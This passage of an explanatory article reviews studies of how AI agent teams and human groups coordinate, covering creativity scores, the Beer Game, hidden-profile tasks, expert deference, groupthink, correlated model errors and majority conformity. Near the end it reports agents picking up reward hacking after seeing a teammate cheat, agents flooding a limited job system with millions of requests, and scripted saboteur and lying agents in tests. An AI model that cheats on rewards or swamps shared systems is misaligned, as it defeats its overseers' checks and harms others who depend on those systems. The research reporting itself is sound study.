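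The human participants were 462 people in 114 teams of three or six. The researchers recruited them through university and college mailing lists and a participant pool at Cambridge's business school, and paid each person £15 for about an hour. Their average age was 28, and just over half were students. Each team had up to 12 minutes per task and produced three ideas, of which 341 in total were usable. The agent teams used GPT-4.1, o3 at low or high reasoning effort, or a mixture of o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and produced 4,541 ideas.

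Five trained human judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. GPT-4.1 had first rewritten all the ideas in the same plain style, in under 100 words, so that polished prose wouldn't reveal which ideas came from agents or raise their ratings. This step matters because length can affect scores. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes an experiment in which an automated scorer gave higher scores to ideas that people had written with ChatGPT, mostly because they were longer, while human judges preferred those from teams of people.

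Hu and colleagues put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. Agent teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. The researchers express the gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

*d* = (average of agent ideas − average of human ideas) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The agent teams' ideas scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than the human teams' ideas, which is a very large difference. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, an agent team's idea beats a human team's idea about 86% of the time. Nearly all of the advantage came from novelty, where agents scored 0.532 and people scored 0.309. Their usefulness scores, 0.583 and 0.569, were too close to count as a difference.

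Agents also produced all of the ten most creative ideas on each task, but they wrote about 93% of the ideas. A fairer comparison is the 95th-percentile score, which was 0.47 for agents' ideas and 0.31 for people's. People wrote only 7% of the ideas but had 12 of the top 60 places when the researchers ranked ideas by novelty alone, and 15 of the top 60 by usefulness alone. Their ideas were rarely both very novel and very useful.

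A single agent working alone easily beat the human teams, scoring between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model. The best team arrangement for each model scored between 0.298 and 0.345. Single agents therefore achieved roughly 70% to 80% of the best agent teams' lead over the human teams. The remainder may slightly overstate the benefit of teamwork, because it compares the best of several arrangements with only 30 single-agent ideas per model.

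Discussion helped GPT-4.1, the weaker model, most. GPT-4.1 teams that skipped discussion and submitted their highest-rated idea scored below a single GPT-4.1 agent. When the teams repeatedly proposed a new idea and rated it against the old ones, their score rose by 45%. The same method added only 6.5% for o3 with high reasoning effort, perhaps because a model that reasons at length already does some of this in its own reasoning. Increasing team size from three to six didn't help the agent teams or the human teams.

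Hu and colleagues didn't test people working alone, so their results don't show how much the human teams gained or lost by working together. The volunteers also worked in small groups for only twelve minutes, which is a limited test of what people can do.

### Why the two results can both be true

Group Binary Search is much closer to a pure test of coordination than the creativity study, which mostly rewards what each member contributes. In the creativity study, an agent with a clever idea about plastic waste can write the whole answer itself. Its teammates may improve the idea or offer a better one, but their own good ideas can't easily spoil it. In Group Binary Search, a correction that would be exactly right if one player made it becomes a mistake when three players make it at once. The arithmetic is also so easy that individual skill helps little.

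Together, the two studies show that the creativity result is not evidence that agents coordinate better than humans in general. They don't quite establish that agents are good at ideas and bad at adjusting to each other, because they used different models, and the strongest reasoning models in the creativity study were not tested on the number game. DeepSeek's results also show that the choice of model can matter a lot within a single task.

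### Supply chains, hidden words and matching answers

Agents can do very well in the Beer Game, a game without talking that business schools have used for decades. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take weeks. People tend to forget about beer that is already on its way, so they order too much, and a small change in demand causes large swings at the factory.

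*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the game over three years. In the headline result, agents cut costs by up to 80%, but they had a spending limit and an extra agent that told everyone the current customer demand. Without such help, teams of Qwen-3 4B agents still cut costs by 77%, and GPT-5 mini by 33%. Older models such as GPT-4o mini had costs about twice as high as the students'.

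Some runs cost far more than average. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but one of its 30 runs cost 8,644, well above the human average. Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences came from the agents. The differences grew over the weeks and from the retailer up towards the factory, much as the classic swings do. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for each order didn't help, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering rule and weren't just making random mistakes.

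Training fixed much of this, but only when the agents learned together. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the experience of all four roles, and the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst run cost 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each role to reduce its own costs, the team did worse than with no training. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that agents in the same game could repeat the human mistake of thinking too short-term and amplifying the swings, though their decisions were steadier than people's.

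The Beer Game is a fairly forgiving test of teamwork, because a player can do well with a sensible ordering rule and some patience. People are also known to play it badly. Still, the Qwen agents coordinated far better than the students without exchanging messages, which shows that agents can adjust to one another.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored lower than groups of people at guessing a secret word, and groups that mixed people with agents scored highest. Each guess was scored by how close it was in meaning to the secret word. Each player had ten guesses, then passed the best one to the next player, for ten rounds.

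The agents stuck too closely to the guess they received as a hint. In 99% of their rounds they searched near it, however poor it was, while people with a bad hint were more willing to try something unrelated. Only 37% of the words agents guessed in a game were distinct. Showing agents the whole history or letting them write advice to the next player made no significant difference. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the average score from about 65 to 73, but groups that included people reached 88.

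This seems at odds with the creativity study, where agents scored higher on novelty. One likely reason is that most of those agents were told to produce new ideas or make major changes, and GPT-4.1 gained very little from discussion without such instructions. The prompt in the word game only asked for a guess. People also helped the agents in the word game, and language models can help human groups too. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model that summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members raised the share of human groups that agreed on the right job candidate from 33% to 57%.

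Some coordination requires only that everyone make the same choice. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often succeed, because 1, 50 and 100 stand out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models two sets of 14 questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for an earlier study. They scored coordination as the probability that two randomly chosen players would pick the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With four options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 4.

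When told to match the other players, a mixed set of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where many answers depended on what stands out in a particular culture. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-oss-120B sometimes argued at length before choosing the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models to the human level or above. Models from the same family also matched each other much more often than mixed ones, which is an advantage when the only goal is to agree.

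### Which group loses more of what its members know?

Unlike these experiments, *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* measures process loss in both human and agent groups, using a logic puzzle called the Wason task. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Players must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. The paper compared 500 online chats between people with discussions among three agents, which ran on small open models from the Qwen3 family and gpt-oss-20b. Everyone answered alone before the discussion started.

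Talking raised the average human score from 0.59 to 0.71, as large a gain as any of the agent groups made. But 48% of human groups finished below their best member's starting score, compared with 22% to 28% of groups of identical agents and 30% to 41% of mixed groups. On this measure, the agent groups made better use of their members' abilities, as Patel's argument would predict.

Part of the explanation is that copies of one model often start with similar answers, so their best member is barely ahead of the others and the group has less room to fall below it. On average, human groups ended 0.06 below their best member, which is within the agent groups' range of 0.08 below to 0.11 above.

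The best result came from groups of three copies of Qwen3-14B, which did better than their best member had at the start about half the time. The agents in these groups were also easily talked out of a correct answer. Among those that had fully solved the puzzle before the chat, 62% ended with a wrong answer, compared with 20% of people who had solved it beforehand.

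## Whether agent teams use what their members know

Every player in the Wason task sees the same four cards, but members of a real team usually know different things, which is often why the team exists. Patel expects AI firms to do especially well here, because their members would pass on everything they learn. Psychologists study how teams pool such knowledge with the hidden profile tasks mentioned earlier, in which the facts that everyone shares also point to the wrong choice.

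### How people handle hidden facts

Suppose a committee of three has to choose between candidates A and B. Four facts favour A, and all three members know them. Seven equally strong facts favour B, but only one of these is known to all three, and each member alone knows two of the other six. Each member therefore sees four facts for A and three for B, and prefers A. If they pooled their facts, they would see seven for B and four for A, and prefer B.

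*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups use facts that only some of their members know. Students at Miami University read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and met in groups of four to choose one. One candidate had twice as many good points as either rival. When every member had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose him, compared with 18% of 38 groups when each member saw only two of his eight good points. The researchers had told the students beforehand that other members might have information they lacked.

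Discussion often increased support for the wrong candidate. In the groups whose facts all leaned towards the same wrong candidate, the share of members supporting him rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with split facts chose the best candidate, but each happened to have at least two members who already preferred him. Similarly, in the reasoning problems described earlier, a correct member usually needed an ally.

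Stasser and Titus blame two biases. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, and *k* people know it, then

chance that the group hears the fact = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Shared facts can therefore dominate the conversation even if nobody hides anything.

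Later research found much the same. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked far more about facts all members knew than about facts only one member knew, and found the right answer less often when the facts were split among members. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

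### Agents on the same kind of task

Anthropic gave hidden profile tasks to groups of four Claude agents in August 2026. The groups chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and voted after a discussion. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the tasks weren't too difficult for the models.

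Anthropic had no human groups for comparison, but an earlier study did. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gave three tasks to 24 groups of four people and to groups of four GPT-4.1 agents. In one task, four village leaders have to choose an evacuation route. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only someone who knows both facts can tell that the bridge is about to flood.

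| Share choosing correctly | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and about 31% for the agents. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well people and agents share knowledge, and people did better, but it covers only three tasks and one model from 2025.

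Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and ran 15 models on it. Groups with the facts split among their members averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano agents were no better after talking than before. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

The agents mostly failed to share their facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in a normal discussion. When the harness made every agent begin by listing everything it knew, they scored 92.6%. Groups that were only told to share all their information scored 46.7% in a test on three tasks. The standard prompt asked for messages of one or two sentences, which may have discouraged sharing, but each agent usually had only one private fact to pass on.

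A short procedure also helped a lot. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Then all the agents summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80% with this procedure, though nobody had told them that their information differed. Telling one of the four agents to disagree was simpler but much less dependable. It raised GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 49.2% on the three original tasks but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%.

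Adding members didn't help either. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though each group size was tested on different tasks.

A group may also still give a fact too little weight after a member shares it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that a model gave a fact more weight when it was labeled as known to more members, and people do this too. The paper also cites experiments in which a language model got human groups to share more information without improving their decisions, unlike the facilitator in the hiring study described earlier.

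### When the team knows who the expert is

In a hidden profile, nobody knows at first who has the important facts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the team who has them. They used two survival exercises, one set on the moon and one at sea, in which teams rank 15 items by usefulness, and a version of the student election with four candidates. The teams of four discussed and voted as described earlier.

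The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. They compared four conditions: no agent had this information, one agent had it but the team didn't know which, the team knew which agent had it, and the expert answered alone. As a check, they also gave the information to all four agents. The table shows the average ranking error in the conditions that involved an expert. Each item adds to the error the number of places it is from its correct position, so an item that belongs first but is ranked third adds two.

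| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, team not told | One expert, team told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Pappu and colleagues split the team's loss into two parts:

identification gap = error when not told − error when told

leveraging gap = error when told − expert's error alone

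A team can lose points by not knowing who its expert is, or by not deferring to an expert it has already identified. On the moon exercise, the first loss was roughly zero and the second was about ten points. Four experts talking to each other did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion wasn't harmful in itself.

Results were better on the election task, where naming the expert removed almost half of the extra error. In another version, the researchers gave each agent the hidden facts about one candidate and told the team who knew about whom. The remaining gap averaged 17%, with a standard error of 18 points, so it may have been zero. Teams therefore came closest to using their members' knowledge on the task most like a hidden profile, when they were told who knew what.

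Stronger instructions didn't solve the problem on the survival exercises. The prompt told agents to adopt the expert's whole ranking, to change it only for a specific reason and to avoid compromise. An automatic search for better wording ended with an instruction to copy the expert exactly. That instruction reduced the error on the moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone had an error of 13.6 in that test.

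The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised too readily. In one moon discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent praised the arguments on both sides and proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more had larger gaps (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. The trend was the same in the sea exercise but wasn't statistically significant. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise this way, but they didn't test models without that training.

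On all three tasks, the gap also grew as teams went from two agents to four and eight, even when everyone knew who the expert was. The expert's view had less influence when there were more non-experts.

Averaging everyone's views also seems to protect teams from sabotage, because it gives a saboteur as little influence as an expert. In a separate test on the survival exercises, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to ruin the team's result, but the team's score barely suffered.

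### How large the gaps are on harder questions

Pappu and colleagues tested mixed teams on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. On these benchmarks, the "expert" was whichever member did best on each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single member | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
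|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The gap between the last column and teams that didn't know which member was the expert ranged from 6.3% on MMLU Pro to the 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam explained earlier. These teams scored only one or two points below their best single member on four of the benchmarks, but fell much further below on MATH-500, where two of the four members got fewer than 40% of the questions right alone.

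These results don't fit the paper's conclusion that deferring to experts is the main difficulty. On SimpleQA, naming the expert raised the team's score by nine points, to within 2.3 points of the ceiling, so most of the loss came from not knowing who the expert was. The same was true to a lesser degree on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Teams that were told who the expert was beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the expert, which a team in real use could not do.

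The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Pappu and colleagues say that human teams match their expert once they know who it is, but they base this on studies from 1982 to 2002 and tested no human groups themselves. The agents in the survival and election tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Newer models may do considerably better, judging by Mythos 5's hidden profile score, but nobody has reported running Mythos 5 on the survival exercises.

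### Teams that practise first

None of these teams had worked together before the task. Several of the same researchers later let a team learn from experience in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). The team combined o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose these older models because newer ones already score so high on many of the tests that they have little room to improve.

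The team practised on 15 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. At first, the agents simply debated each problem and then voted. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to the way the team worked, such as who should speak in each phase, what role each agent should have and what the others should see. The team tried every proposal. If it solved the problem using one, the researchers tested that proposal on five more problems to see whether it helped more generally. They ended up with ten complementary strategies and made no further changes. The models' weights did not change during this process, so what the team learned was a set of instructions.

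DeepSeek-V3 sometimes found cases the others had missed, but it also made mistakes. One strategy therefore has it propose its own solution, then leaves it out while the other two check the disputed steps. On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies and writes up a solution from each. Then o3-mini checks the written reasoning for errors and picks the best-supported answer.

The agents sometimes solved problems together that none of them had solved alone. On one competition problem, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude all started with wrong answers. o3-mini had the right method but counted five prime numbers instead of six. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude checked the result, and the team got the right answer.

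Across five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member. When o3-mini played all the roles with about the same total computing, it reached 58.7%. More computing therefore explains about half of the team's lead. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored 56.0%, so the team seems to have needed members that make different mistakes.

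The team also beat the 59.0% scored by a hypothetical selector that always picks the right answer if any member found it alone. Some of the difference could come from extra attempts, since the team had ten strategies to try and the selector had only one answer from each model.

A second team practised on science questions and gained much less. The team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, averaged 72.8% on three sets of knowledge and logic questions, compared with 72.1% for a single Gemini agent using a similar amount of computation. For 87.9% of the questions, at least one of the team's ten solutions was right, so the team often produced the right answer but didn't choose it.

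### Why mathematics helped

Pappu and colleagues explain the difference by demonstrability, or how easily others can recognise a correct answer. To measure it, they showed ten small models from outside the teams one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. The share of times that these judges chose the correct one became the benchmark's score. The researchers then ranked eight benchmarks by this score and by how far the team beat its strongest member. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

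ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks and *n* is the number of benchmarks. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. AIME 2026 ranked first on both lists, with a demonstrability of 0.69 and a gain of 29 points. On a set of physics problems, the judges chose correctly only 42% of the time, and the team gained 6 points.

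This fits what psychologists found in human groups, but there are only eight benchmarks, and three are the same competition in different years. The gains also include the benefit of extra computing. When the team is compared with the single agent that had similar computing, the correlation falls to about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few benchmarks. On AIME 2026, where demonstrability was highest, the team led that agent by only 2.7 points.

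Still, practice raised the team's average score on the mathematics and physics problems by more than 12 points, from 54.1% with plain debate. This supports Ho and Denain's expectation that agents can learn teamwork. It also suggests that the failures in the earlier study were partly due to untrained discussion and don't set a fixed limit on what agent teams can do.

### When the lone voice is lying

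A team that listens more to lone dissenters will find more hidden facts, but some lone dissenters are wrong or dishonest. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the routes. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The listener didn't know that any scout might be unreliable.

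The listener could still work out which scout was unreliable, because the scouts' reports overlapped. If one scout repeatedly says that a road is fast while two others say it is slow, the listener can start ignoring the first. Anthropic compared the models with two rules, one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

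Teams do better in the hidden profile test if they believe the agent who contradicts the group's view, but in the scout test they do better if they ignore that agent. Making agents more sceptical of unusual claims would therefore help them resist lying scouts but make them even more likely to dismiss hidden facts, and making them more open would do the reverse. The same trade-off appeared in the survival exercises, where the agents' habit of compromising reduced the influence of both experts and saboteurs.

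People deal with this by trusting some sources more than others. A court gives less weight to a witness who stands to gain, but protects a lone witness from being shouted down. A colleague who is often wrong gets a reputation for it. Anthropic points out that agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them, and it suggests building some of these checks into agent systems. More capable models may also get better at telling the two situations apart, since Mythos 5 did well on both tests.

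## Groupthink and shared mistakes among copies of a model

The listener in Anthropic's scout test could catch the liar because the other scouts had looked at the roads themselves. If all the scouts had used the same faulty map, their agreement would not have been evidence that they were right. Agents on a team can agree on a wrong answer through conformity or correlated errors. In conformity, members start with different answers and change them to match the others. With correlated errors, they make the same mistake before anyone speaks, because they think alike.

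Suppose five copies of a model review a contract and all approve a clause they should have rejected. If three of them objected at first and then dropped their objections during the discussion, they conformed. If none of them found a problem, they share a blind spot. Collecting each copy's answer before the discussion shows which happened. Keeping the copies apart until they have answered prevents conformity but does nothing about a shared blind spot.

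### Groupthink in people and in agents

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" with *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a book about foreign policy disasters such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. President Kennedy's advisers were capable and got on well. Some had serious doubts about the plan but kept quiet, and the group mistook their silence for agreement. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He thought this was more likely if the group was under stress, had little contact with outsiders, had no set method for comparing options, and had a leader who announced a preference early. He based the theory on case studies, and later laboratory tests supported only parts of it.

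The conditions in Janis's account of groupthink fit agents much better than the motives do. Agents have no careers to protect, and copies that started a minute ago have had no time to become loyal to each other. But copies of one model are more alike than the members of any cabinet, they often see only what the harness shows them, and a lead agent may announce its plan before the helpers begin. Agents also give in to each other, as the experts in the survival exercises did when they compromised with non-experts.

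Lattimer and colleagues count groupthink among the ideas from human management that apply to agents. In their work on mathematical proofs, they found that a simple system of agents settles into one line of reasoning and stays there, which they call an idea basin.

Janis's remedies were mostly changes in procedure. He recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, that separate groups work on the same question, and that someone argue against the favoured plan. A harness can impose all of these on agents, whatever their motives, but they don't always work. Telling one agent to disagree improved GPT-4.1's performance on the hidden profile tasks but made Gemini 2.5 Flash's much worse.

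### How many opinions a team really has

A formula from statistics shows how much correlated errors cost. Suppose *n* agents each estimate the cost of a bridge and the team takes the average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same error. The team's average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

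effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Each agent's error has a part shared with the other agents and a part of its own. Averaging cancels out most of the individual parts, because some estimates are too high and others too low, but the shared part remains no matter how many agents are added. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* agents has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates has variance σ²/*k*, and setting the two equal gives *k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

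With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the effective number of independent agents is 100/50.5, or about 2. If each agent is typically off by 10%, the average of 100 independent agents would be off by about 1%, compared with about 7% at a correlation of 0.5.

| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
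| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds almost nothing in the last three columns. The formula assumes all members are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. It applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to votes. A different formula applies when a team needs just one correct answer from many attempts, but correlated failures still reduce the value of each extra attempt.

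### How alike the models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

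Models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. This was also true of more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. A team that combines the best models from several companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

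These percentages leave out how often two models fail on the same question, so they are not the *r* in the formula. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since people who get a question wrong often choose the same tempting answer. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the models with people on these questions, but they cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

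Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to try.

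A December 2026 study comes closer to measuring an effective number of opinions. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and they collectively missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found.

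If each model were equivalent to one human reviewer, and human reviewers erred independently, the formula would give a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.33 between the models. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. The study also measures agreement with people, who may themselves misjudge a paper.

Wei and colleagues found signs of conformity too. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

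### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model can behave very alike, as Anthropic saw when it ran groups of agents in 2026. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject.

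Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic explains that only the model, the harness and the context can make one agent act differently from another. If all three are the same or similar, the agents tend to do the same thing even when they have a huge number of options. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others are therefore likely to make it too.

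In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can gain at the others' expense by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Anthropic's agents could communicate in this game, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total rewards.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic didn't run the test with people, who overload ticket websites in much the same way, so the result doesn't show that agents are worse. But the number game shows how much a group can gain when some players hold back, and identical agents are less likely to split into those who act and those who wait.

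Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, though it expects the benefit to depend on the agents' instructions and how willing the model is to collaborate. It also expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. A firm that made a thousand copies of its best engineer, as Patel imagines, would be closer to those experiments.

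### Following the majority

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a similar effect in language models. On their own, the models did very well on a simple visual test, but peer pressure led them to give wrong answers with confidence.

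*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the majority influences each agent. Groups of 50 copies of a model chose between two opinions, such as preferring cats or dogs, or supporting mandatory or voluntary voting. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it each other agent's current opinion and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt didn't ask for agreement. The agents didn't give each other reasons and had no memory, even of their own last answer.

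The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Almost every case fitted the same S-shaped curve:

chance of choosing A = ½ (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The number *h* is the model's own bias towards A, and β is how strongly it responds to the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

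Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. When 45 of the 50 agents support B, *m* is −0.8 and the agent chooses A about 6% of the time. The group is then likely to stay with B, even though its members lean towards A when nobody influences them.

Whether a group can get stuck like this depends on both numbers. It can happen if β is greater than 1 and the bias, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

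√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. A group with a bias of 0.1 can therefore get stuck on the opinion it would normally reject, while a bias of 0.4 would eventually pull it back.

When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When 45 of the 50 agents started with the second, almost every group settled on it. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the initial split.

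By this measure, Gemma 3 27B groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite groups on about 60% and GPT-5 mini groups on about 30%. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with about 95% of their members on the side the model disfavoured. The formula correctly predicted which pairs the groups would stay stuck on and which they would recover on. The researchers also shifted some groups permanently by adding agents that never changed their opinion and later removing them.

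De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they depart from the opinion they would reach from an even split. The test also makes conformity easy. Each agent sees opinions without arguments, so it can base its answer on little except the majority and its own bias, and many of the questions have no right answer. The models were small or ran with little or no reasoning. Still, more advanced models followed the majority more closely, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

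Agents can copy what others do as well as what they say. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it.

### What changes as the group grows

A group can develop a preference that none of its members had at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. Nobody asked the whole group to agree, but agents that keep trying to match their partners usually all end up using the same word.

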